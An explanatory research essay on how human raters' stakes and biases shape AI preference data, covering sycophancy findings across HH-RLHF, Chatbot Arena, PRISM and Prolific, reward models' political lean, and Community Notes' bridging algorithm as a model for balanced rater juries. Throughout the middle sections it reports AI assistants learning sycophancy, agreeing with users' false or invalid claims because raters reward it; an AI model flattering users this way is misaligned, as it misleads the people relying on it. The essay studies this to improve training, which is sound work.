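For InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI relied on about 40 contractors, screened partly for how well they handled sensitive requests. Later datasets drew on more people. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, including groups that match the UK and US populations on census measures. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Meta's Community Alignment dataset, whose raters were in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India and earned $28 to $90 an hour.

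Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, asks members of the public in the UK and US to talk to two unnamed models and compare them. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers this project up to June 2026. On Chatbot Arena, a public voting site, anyone can put their own questions to two models and vote for the answer they prefer.

The table compares three of these datasets with HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022.

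| Dataset | Raters | Comparisons | Average per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 115 | 169,352 | 1,473 |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 18 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 65 |
| Prolific's project | 23,707 | 50,769 (excluding ties) | 2 |

Each rater made so many of the choices in HH-RLHF that a few people's beliefs could noticeably affect the data. PRISM and Community Alignment include groups balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but such groups can still lean to one side politically. Balancing demographics may also fail to account for most of the differences between raters. Prolific found that age, country, education and ethnicity together explained only about 1% of the differences in how people judged, such as whether they put more weight on accuracy or on style.

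Today's commercial assistants may have different raters, and some of those raters are AIs. According to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), Anthropic trained Claude 2's reward model on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness.

### How often raters have a stake

Few requests to AI systems are about politics. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) used AI models to classify 4.3 million conversations from three public collections. Zu counted a conversation as political if any of the user's messages dealt with public affairs, including practical matters such as how to claim a benefit. The last column of the table is the product of the other two.

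| Collection | Political conversations | Political conversations where the user takes a position | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (public ChatGPT services) | 3.3% | 8.2% | 0.3% |
| LMSYS-Chat (Chatbot Arena and a related demo) | 3.9% | 10.6% | 0.4% |
| ShareChat (conversations users made public) | 18.7% | 27.8% | 5.2% |

The second row is the best guide to a voting site, though it dates from 2023. It suggests that voters had a political stake in between 0.4% and 4% of their questions. The lower figure leaves out people who asked a neutral question but hoped for a particular answer, while the higher one includes many people who only wanted help with a form.

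When the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election, the political share of American users' conversations on WildChat jumped by 3.9 percentage points, and the share of those political conversations in which users took a position rose by 8.5 points. Preference data from an election week would therefore contain more questions on which raters have a stake, and partisans also seem to judge news with more bias at that time.

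Personal stakes are probably more common than political ones. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, took up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept those in which the user made a claim. These made up at least 26% of the examples from Chatbot Arena, 36% from HH-RLHF and 22% from Community Alignment. The claims included statements of fact, moral judgments, and opinions about the user's own work. Users may not mind being corrected on a date, but someone who calls her own poem good probably hopes the assistant will agree.

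Some datasets are designed to contain more charged questions. According to *PLURAL* (2026), raters for Community Alignment were told to discuss "something important to you or that represents your values", with religion, family and politics among the examples. PRISM's raters received the same instruction.

### Do raters reward agreement?

Sharma and colleagues provided the best-known early evidence that raters reward *sycophancy*, which is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. They then estimated how much each feature mattered:

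P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if neither does. Each α is that feature's weight, and σ is the same S-shaped function that turns a difference in reward scores into a probability.

The formula predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs it had not been fitted to, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of whether it won. But raters also rewarded truthfulness, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

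Sharma and colleagues also tested whether people would choose a persuasive falsehood over a correction. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. For each, an AI model produced a helpful correction and thousands of answers that agreed with the user. A reward model then picked the most appealing of those answers, and five crowdworkers without internet access compared that answer with the correction.

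The crowdworkers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. They had not stated the misconceptions themselves and had no evident stake in them, so their mistakes are better evidence of low truth sensitivity than of congruence bias. The reward model for Claude 2 had a similar weakness, scoring the agreeable answer above the helpful correction for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

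Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore had an AI model judge both whether each user's claim was valid and how much each answer agreed with it. On a test set, the model's verdicts about inappropriate agreement matched those of human experts about 93% of the time.

The table shows how often raters preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

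| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In many pairs, the two answers were equally agreeable. Among the rest, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Part of this modest advantage was justified, since raters clearly favored answers that agreed with valid claims.

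The +23.4 for invalid moral claims on Chatbot Arena is the closest these data come to a reversal. Voters chose the more agreeable answer much more often than the less agreeable one, even though the user was wrong. But the more agreeable answer did not always endorse the claim, because a gentle correction counts as more agreeable than a blunt one. Some of the figures may rest on little more than 100 comparisons.

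One explanation is that Chatbot Arena's voters were judging answers to their own questions. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that if raters reward agreement because they like having their views confirmed, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also chooses the answer. But raters for Community Alignment also wrote many of their own prompts, and when a prompt made an invalid moral claim, they slightly preferred the less agreeable answers. These raters were paid and trained, and they chose among answers designed to express different values. Any of these conditions might have reduced the bias.

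Prolific's results suggest that simply pooling votes can exaggerate the reward for flattery. An answer that was one standard deviation more sycophantic than its rival had 1.33 times the odds of winning. About 60% of this effect arose because the more sycophantic models also tended to be more popular for other reasons. After Prolific adjusted for each model's overall strength, the odds ratio fell to 1.12, which would raise an even chance of winning to about 53%. How well an answer achieved the user's goal had a larger effect, with an odds ratio of 1.28. Prolific's business depends on the value of human judgments, but it reported the remaining bias as well as the more favorable result.

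A small bias could matter more as models improve, because a rater choosing between two almost equally good answers has little else to base a choice on. Prolific reports that surface qualities such as length and flattery decided 6.6% of contests in mid-2025 and nearly 9% in 2026, as leading models became more alike.

People also like agreeable assistants when they rate one at a time. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments, one with hypothetical chats and one with live chats. In both, people rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the model again. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier work in which people rated sycophantic models as less biased. Asking raters to mark down biased answers may therefore not help if they cannot recognize bias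 in their own favor.

### Raters' politics and the politics of reward models

Raters with different politics can disagree about the same text. In *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), people labeled online comments about LGBTQ+ news as positive or negative towards that community. Democrats and independents agreed with each other more than either group agreed with Republicans. AI models trained on each group's labels showed the same pattern, so raters' politics can carry over into a model. The study didn't test whether this also happens when raters choose between an assistant's answers.

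Reward models seem to lean left. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested three public reward models that developers had trained on ordinary preference data. The test used 13,855 pairs of AI-written statements, with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic in each pair. All three models gave higher average scores to the left-leaning statements. The lean was strongest on topics such as climate change, while on taxes the right-leaning statements tended to score higher.

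A second experiment makes it doubtful that left-leaning raters are to blame for the models' left lean. Fulay and colleagues took four datasets of everyday, scientific and encyclopedic facts, removed the little political content they found, and trained new reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones. These models had no human preferences to learn from, yet 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset still leaned left.

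Perhaps true statements resemble left-leaning ones because the facts favor the left on some questions. This is plausible for climate change, where one side more often rejects scientific findings. It is less plausible for labor unions, because much of that dispute is about values, yet the new models leaned left there too. True and left-leaning statements may also share a writing style. Fulay and colleagues tested this with a simple model that used only short sequences of words, and found that style might explain the lean in one of the four datasets but not the other three.

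The lean could also come from the text a model learned from before it became a reward model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built from two families of language models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. Among one-word answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The underlying language models differed in the same way before any reward training.

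This shows that reward models can have values that did not come from their raters. But Christian and colleagues studied values about personal achievement and relationships, not political leaning. Fulay and colleagues also cite an earlier finding by Santurkar and colleagues that language models leaned further right before fine-tuning than after it. That difference is hard to explain by the original training text alone.

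Raters can also choose only from the answers they are shown. Zhang and colleagues gave 15,000 people in five countries a choice of answers to everyday questions, and preferences for traditional or secular values varied widely. But when the researchers sampled four answers from a typical AI model, on average only 15% of the sets included one with traditional values. A rater who wants such an answer usually cannot choose it, so a dataset can lean to one side even if its raters are evenly divided.

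Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for features that predict which answers raters choose. Raters in the PRISM dataset preferred a neutral tone and disliked answers that stated firm opinions. In the Community Alignment dataset, an emphasis on sustainability lowered an answer's chance of being chosen by 34 percentage points. Raters may have disliked the politics, or they may have asked for something like travel tips and not wanted advice about the environment. Either way, one would not expect this result if left-leaning raters were pushing models to the left.

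The evidence therefore does not show that raters cause reward models to lean left. To test this directly, researchers could give the same pairs of answers to raters with different politics and train a separate reward model on each group's choices, starting from the same language model each time.

### What a biased pool would choose

Suppose a rater has the same d′ (0.72) and congruence bias (0.97) as the invented judge, and has to choose between a true answer and a false one. On average, the true answer feels stronger by 0.72 standard deviations. If congruence makes the welcome answer feel stronger by 0.97, and the welcome answer is the false one, then:

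P(rater prefers the truth) = Φ((d′ − bias) / √2)

Φ is the inverse of z, so it turns a point on the bell curve back into a proportion. The √2 appears because how strong each answer seems to the rater varies, so the difference between the two varies more than either one. The bias is zero if the rater has no stake, and its sign changes from minus to plus if she welcomes the truth.

The last column of the table shows the gap in scores that a reward model would learn from these choices. This gap is the natural logarithm of the odds that the truth wins.

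| Raters | Chance of preferring the truth | Truth's score minus falsehood's score |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn to the falsehood | 43% | −0.28 |
| No stake | 69% | +0.82 |
| Drawn to the truth | 88% | +2.02 |
| Half drawn to each | 66% | +0.65 |

A balanced pool of raters is only slightly less accurate than a disinterested one, because bias raises accuracy by 19 percentage points among raters drawn to the truth and lowers it by 26 among those drawn to the falsehood. The truth keeps its majority until about 85% of raters lean towards the falsehood if the rest lean towards the truth, or about 73% if the rest have no stake.

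Training can turn even a slim majority for the falsehood into a large advantage. In a standard mathematical description of training, which Christian and colleagues use, training multiplies the odds of giving one answer rather than another by e^(β × score gap), where β is larger when the developer optimizes harder for reward. With a β of 10, the gap of 0.28 in the first row would make the odds of the false answer about 17 times as high as before.

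These results depend on congruence changing how strong an answer feels. If it only lowers the threshold for accepting congruent claims, raters who have to pick one of two answers would not show the bias, and every group would prefer the truth 69% of the time. The experiments with paired syllogisms provided some evidence for this, but under unusually favorable conditions.

The bias may also be much smaller than 0.97. If the more agreeable answer wins 59% of the time, as in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, agreement adds only about 0.32 to how strong an answer feels. With a bias of that size, even raters drawn to the falsehood would prefer the truth about 61% of the time, so a pool made up entirely of them would still favor the truth. But the 59% average includes many raters who did not care about the answer and many users who were right.

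An average like this could easily hide a problem. Suppose raters have a stake in 4% of questions, and on those questions they are all drawn to the falsehood. The truth would then win 68% of comparisons overall instead of 69%, which few people would notice, but it would lose most comparisons on that 4% of questions.

### When the question reveals the answer the user wants

A balanced pool of raters keeps a reward model favoring the truth only if the model cannot infer which way each rater leans, and prompts often reveal this. Suppose crime has fallen, half the raters write "I think crime has risen", and the other half write "I think crime has fallen". Each rater then judges answers to her own prompt. Raters prefer the true answer in 66% of all comparisons, but in only 43% of those that follow the first prompt. A reward model that takes the prompt into account can learn to score the false answer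 higher for people who already believe it.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* makes the same point about preference data in general. If raters on opposite sides of an issue all reward agreement with the prompt, their biases do not cancel out, and the assistant learns to agree with whichever side the user is on. It would have no consistent political slant, so a test that measured only left or right lean could miss the problem. Removing users' opinions from the prompts before training might help, although the wording of a question can also reveal what the user thinks.

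### What the datasets leave out

No public preference dataset appears to record how likely raters thought each answer was to be true before they read it, or which answer they hoped was right. PRISM links each rating to a profile of the rater's background and general preferences about AI. Community Alignment has at least 10 raters for each of 2,582 prompts, which lets researchers see how people disagree about the same answers. HH-RLHF does not identify which rater made which choice, so researchers cannot check whether the same people consistently favored one side.

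Prolific is now asking its raters to complete psychological questionnaires, including some on decision-making and attitudes towards AI. The answers may explain why some people are more decisive than others, but they seem less likely to identify raters with a strong congruence bias, since Hubeny and colleagues found no general trait that reliably predicted it.

Asking raters about each question directly would be more useful. Before seeing any answers, they could say how likely they think a claim is to be true and whether they want it to be. They would then choose between a true answer and an equally well-written false one. If raters with the same prior chose differently depending on what they hoped, that would suggest a stake. A second group could rate the same answers one at a time, which would show whether choosing between two answers reduces the bias.

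## Can mixing judges of opposing views recover the truth?

Mixing judges from opposing sides can recover the truth if their biases point in opposite directions and the judges don't choose what to judge. Mixing them does not correct mistakes that both sides make. Requiring the two sides to agree also leaves many true claims without a verdict.

### Which errors cancel

Averaging many judgments removes errors that differ from person to person, because some people guess too high and others too low, but it leaves the errors that everyone shares. A panel whose members all lean the same way can therefore be less reliable than any one of them.

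Suppose everyone on a panel behaves like the invented judge described earlier, who accepts 55% of congruent falsehoods and 45% of incongruent truths. The panel accepts a claim if more than half its members do. The table shows how often it would accept two kinds of claim if members made their errors independently.

| Panel | Falsehood that suits the left | Truth that embarrasses the left |
|---|---|---|
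| One left-leaning judge | 55% | 45% |
| 100 left-leaning judges | 82% | 13% |
| 50 left-leaning and 50 right-leaning judges | Under 1% | Over 99% |

The one-sided panel makes the reversal much worse, because when many members share a lean, their vote nearly always follows it. The balanced panel almost eliminates the reversal.

Real panels would do less well than the last row, because some falsehoods look plausible to everyone. If the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, the typical error of an average of n judges, as a share of one judge's error, is:

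√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If judges' errors have a correlation of 0.2, averaging 100 judges leaves an error 46% as large as a single judge's, and adding more judges cannot reduce it below about 45%. Mixing judges of opposing views also works best when the two sides are about equally biased.

### Panels of laypeople and professional fact-checkers

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) tested balanced panels on 207 articles that Facebook's systems had selected, often because they seemed likely to mislead. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article, spending up to 30 minutes on each one in the first batch. The 1,128 Americans recruited on Mechanical Turk each read only the headline and opening lines of 20 randomly chosen articles. Both groups rated the articles on seven scales related to accuracy, which the researchers averaged.

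The fact-checkers often disagreed. The average correlation between two fact-checkers' ratings was 0.62, and all three put an article in the same category, such as "true" or "misleading", only 49% of the time. The correlation was lower for political articles (0.56) than for others (0.69).

The researchers then averaged the ratings of equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. When participants could see the publisher's name, the average rating of eight laypeople correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which was not clearly lower than 0.62. Without the publisher's name, it took 12 laypeople to do about as well. With 22 laypeople and the publisher's name, the correlation rose to 0.66.

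This comparison somewhat favors the laypeople, because the average of three fact-checkers is less erratic than one fact-checker. If a fourth fact-checker's ratings correlated at 0.62 with those of each of the others, they would correlate at about 0.72 with the average of the three. Even so, the laypeople came close after spending about 36 seconds per article and doing no research.

A panel of 26 people who were shown each article's publisher would rate a randomly chosen true article above one that was not true 86% of the time. Panels did better when the fact-checkers were unanimous about an article than when the fact-checkers disagreed.

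The experiment is good evidence for averaging judgments, but weaker evidence that mixing the parties made the panels accurate by canceling out opposing biases. Panels of 26 Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers about as well as balanced panels did, while panels of Republicans agreed less than panels of Democrats. If the fact-checkers leaned left, this measure would make Democrats look more accurate than they were.

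More reflective people also agreed more with the fact-checkers. Choosing only them did not significantly improve a panel of 26, but it roughly halved the number of people needed to match the agreement between fact-checkers.

### Judges who choose what to judge

Allen and colleagues assigned articles at random, and warned that their results might not apply where people choose what to rate. Twitter, now X, had begun testing such a system, *Birdwatch*, in January 2021. Volunteers on Birdwatch, later renamed Community Notes, write notes on posts they think are misleading, and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are.

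In 2022, Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand found that Birdwatch contributors disproportionately flagged and rated content they disagreed with, according to Laprevotte's *Needs More Ratings* (2026). The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, says in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026) that American contributors also tend to write notes on the other side's posts and to rate their own side's notes as helpful.

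A contributor who checks only the other party's posts may be right every time, but her own party's falsehoods will go unchecked unless someone else looks for them. And because contributors choose which posts to check, a program with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans can have a one-sided panel for almost every post.

Twitter's first rule approved a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". The rule did not account for which side the raters came from, so a note could reach 84% if nearly all of them came from one side.

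### How the bridging rule works

Twitter replaced that rule with a *bridging algorithm*, which favors notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe it. A rating counts as 1 if the rater found the note helpful and 0 if not, and X now counts "somewhat helpful" as 0.5. The algorithm predicts each rating as the sum of four parts:

predicted rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

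The first term, μ, is the overall mean, which reflects how readily people rate notes as helpful. The rater term is higher for people who rate all notes generously. The two f's are viewpoint factors, which place each rater and each note on a single scale. Their product raises the predicted rating when both are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The note term measures how much more helpful people found the note than their generosity and viewpoint would suggest.

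The algorithm finds the values that best reproduce all the ratings, without any labels for who is liberal or conservative. The resulting scale reflects whichever division best explains who agrees with whom.

The algorithm also penalizes large values, and the penalty is five times as heavy for the note and rater terms (0.15) as for the viewpoint factors (0.03). It therefore attributes ratings to viewpoint as far as possible before attributing them to the note itself. A note qualifies if its own term is at least 0.40. The algorithm labels it "not helpful" if the term is −0.08 or below, and a note in between needs more ratings. To qualify, X now also requires a note to have a viewpoint factor between −0.5 and 0.5 and to meet some other conditions.

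Here are two invented notes with 40 ratings each. Suppose the overall mean and the rater term add up to 0.30 for every rater, and the viewpoint factor is −1 for left-leaning raters and +1 for right-leaning raters.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who found it helpful | 17 of 20 | 32 of 32 |
| Right-leaning raters who found it helpful | 17 of 20 | 2 of 8 |
| Share of all raters | 85% | 85% |
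| Note's viewpoint factor | 0 | −0.40 |
| Note's own term | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Result | Qualifies | Needs more ratings |

Both notes would have passed the old 84% rule. Note A averages 0.85 on each side, which is 0.55 above the expected 0.30. Note B averages 1.00 on one side and 0.25 on the other. The midpoint is about 0.63, only 0.33 above the expected 0.30. The rest of Note B's support looks like agreement with its viewpoint.

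By Laprevotte's calculation, the penalty then has the same effect as adding about nine ratings that show no helpfulness beyond what the algorithm expects. It lowers Note A's figure from 0.55 to 0.45 and Note B's to about 0.25. With only 20 ratings in the same proportions, Note A would score 0.38 and have to wait, so a note needs enough ratings as well as agreement.

### Did the rule choose better notes?

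Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested the bridging rule by showing Twitter users potentially misleading tweets with or without notes. In their December 2021 survey of 7,387 people, notes chosen by the bridging rule made people 41% less likely to agree with a tweet's main claim, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. Republicans found the bridging rule's notes about 10 percentage points more helpful than notes chosen by other methods, and Democrats found them about 3 points more helpful.

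In a second survey of 15,935 people, notes chosen by the new rule reduced agreement with the tweet by 26%, with no clear difference between the parties. On Twitter, people who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the post.

These results show that the notes persuaded people from both parties, but not that the notes were true, because a false note that people believed would also reduce agreement with a tweet. The notes also didn't clearly change how accurate people said the tweet was. Wojcik and colleagues suggest that some people accepted that a specific claim was wrong but still thought the tweet expressed a larger truth.

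### Accuracy, speed and coverage

Direct evidence of the notes' accuracy is limited but mostly favorable. Laprevotte cites a 2024 study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. That study covers only one subject, for which good sources are easy to find.

*Fact-check?* (2026) covers a wider range of subjects, using 19,042 posts that X users had asked the AI model Grok to check. X displayed a note on 7.0% of the posts that Grok rated inaccurate and 1.6% of those it rated accurate. Of the notes on posts rated accurate, 37% were legitimate because they added context or corrected details without disputing the main claim. Some of Grok's ratings may also be wrong.

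If displaying a note counts as calling a post misleading, these rates imply a d′ of about 0.67 and a threshold of about 1.8. The system as a whole, including whether anyone wrote a note, was therefore moderately good at telling inaccurate posts from accurate ones, but its threshold was so high that 93% of the inaccurate posts had no visible note.

Most Community Notes that people write never appear. X published 91,670 of the 857,256 notes in Laprevotte's data from November 2025 to August 2026, or about 11%. *Better with Experience* (2026) reports a similar share, 10.1%, for notes about health. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that the share of notes rated helpful had been broadly declining since May 2024. Meta adopted X's algorithm in 2025 and said in September of that year that it had published 6% of more than 15,000 notes, according to Engadget's *Meta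 asks the Oversight Board to weigh in (a little)*.

Published notes also often arrive late. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) gives an average delay of 15.5 hours and attributes it largely to the requirement for agreement across political lines. Two other studies cited by the Oversight Board found averages of 26 and 65.7 hours. Laprevotte cites evidence that about 80% of a post's engagement usually occurs before a note appears. During the riots that followed the 2024 Southport attack in Britain, five prominent accounts that spread false information posted 1,060 times, and only one of those posts received a note.

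Coverage is low partly because of disagreement, but also because some notes get too few ratings. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that met X's main conditions except for the 0.40 threshold. About a third would have passed if they had received more ratings like the ones they already had. Many of these would never get them, because interest in the post had faded.

Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once the evidence from its raters is at least as strong as it was for five notes that X has already published. The comparison includes support and opposition from both sides. In a simulation on past data, this rule added 35,945 notes to those X had published. Notes that both rules chose would have appeared a median of 0.9 hours earlier.

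X sometimes shows notes to randomly chosen users, who are a better check on quality than people who came across the post themselves. These users found the notes added by the looser rule helpful 86% of the time, compared with 91% for all the notes X published. But the looser rule also made it easier for accounts to get notes published by working together. Five established accounts could get 17.7% of the notes they targeted published, up from 4.0%. Blocking notes became harder, and a single account could block only 5.6% of its targets, down from 24.4%.

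### When agreement is not truth

The bridging formula has no term for whether a note is true. A false note that persuaded 17 of 20 raters on each side would get the same score as Note A. Although balancing the raters removes errors that divide the two sides, it can make shared errors look especially trustworthy.

The Oversight Board is particularly concerned that two large groups that disagree about most things may share a prejudice against a minority, and that their agreement could then serve as the "bridge" that gets a false note about that minority published. Minorities with less access to the internet would also have fewer raters to object. South Asian organizations gave the Board some evidence of majorities dominating notes in India, but the Board said it was hard to know how general the problem was.

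A single scale may also miss the division that matters. Wojcik and colleagues used only one viewpoint factor because a second barely improved the predictions, reducing the typical error from 0.076 to 0.073. Their data came from American users, whose politics fits a single scale fairly well. Elsewhere, people may be divided by religion, language, ethnicity and caste at the same time. An expert who advised the Oversight Board pointed out that the algorithm could even divide people into fans and critics of a soccer star, if that best explained the ratings. Two members of the same religious majority could then count as opponents when rating a note about a religious minority. Designers could technically use several scales, but each extra one requires more data.

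Even with the right scale, true notes on divisive subjects may never qualify. Suppose raters respond to notes as the invented judge responds to claims, so 80% of one side and 45% of the other find a true note helpful. The midpoint of those rates is 0.625. With the same expected rating of 0.30, the note's own term could not exceed about 0.33, however many people rated it. The term for a false note, which 55% of one side and 20% of the other find helpful, could not exceed 0.08. The rule would score the true note higher but publish neither. A simple majority vote with equal numbers from each side would accept the true note and reject the false one.

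The exact result depends on how generous raters are, but the problem is general. *Community Notes* (2025) warns that bridging favors topics people can agree on and may neglect contentious claims that can be checked. In research submitted to the Oversight Board, about half the notes covered "soft news" such as culture and lifestyle, while well-sourced notes on politically charged events often went unpublished. Another study found that for 74% of misleading posts with accurate proposed notes, users never saw those notes.

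This caution is partly deliberate. Wojcik and colleagues chose heavy penalties because they thought publishing a bad note would do more harm than missing a good one. That is reasonable for labels that millions of people see, but it makes the rule less useful where a reversal is most likely, because in those cases one side resists the truth.

### Panels for AI preference data

Researchers have proposed several ways to train AI systems without averaging away raters' disagreements. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes methods that account for different groups, including MaxMin-RLHF, which aims to improve results for the group an assistant serves worst. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) replaces the single reward model with a set of models that together reflect the range of raters' preferences. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026)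 also keeps groups' preferences separate and tests this with 60 simulated raters who prefer short, detailed or technical answers.

These methods suit questions of taste or values, where more than one answer can be right. On a factual question, they could preserve a reversal of truth's advantage. If one group prefers a welcome falsehood to the truth, a reward model that faithfully represents the group will also score the falsehood higher.

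Bridging would instead favor answers that both groups like. A developer could treat each AI answer as a note, estimate viewpoint factors from raters' past choices, and reward the assistant only for the answer's own term. This would reduce the reward for telling users what they want to hear, as long as people who disagreed with the user also rated the answer. But an assistant trained this way might learn to avoid contested facts, because vague answers offend neither side.

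Most public preference data would not support such a calculation. Wojcik and colleagues needed at least five ratings for each note and ten from each rater to fit their model. HH-RLHF cannot meet the second requirement because it does not link choices to raters. Community Alignment is more promising because some of its prompts have many raters.

A developer could also hire a jury for each factual question, with equal numbers from each side, and ask which answer is more accurate. Assigning jurors at random would keep them from choosing questions they had a stake in, and about half would not share the political views of the person who wrote the prompt. Voting also helped the human judges of AI debates, though those judges had little stake in the answers.

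Such juries might be affordable. Allen and colleagues paid about $0.90 for ten people to rate an article. At that price, ten people could judge each of the 169,352 comparisons in HH-RLHF for about $150,000. The real cost would probably be several times higher, because reading two full answers takes longer than reading a headline and a few lines. A developer could save money by using juries only for contested factual questions, which are a small share of what people ask.
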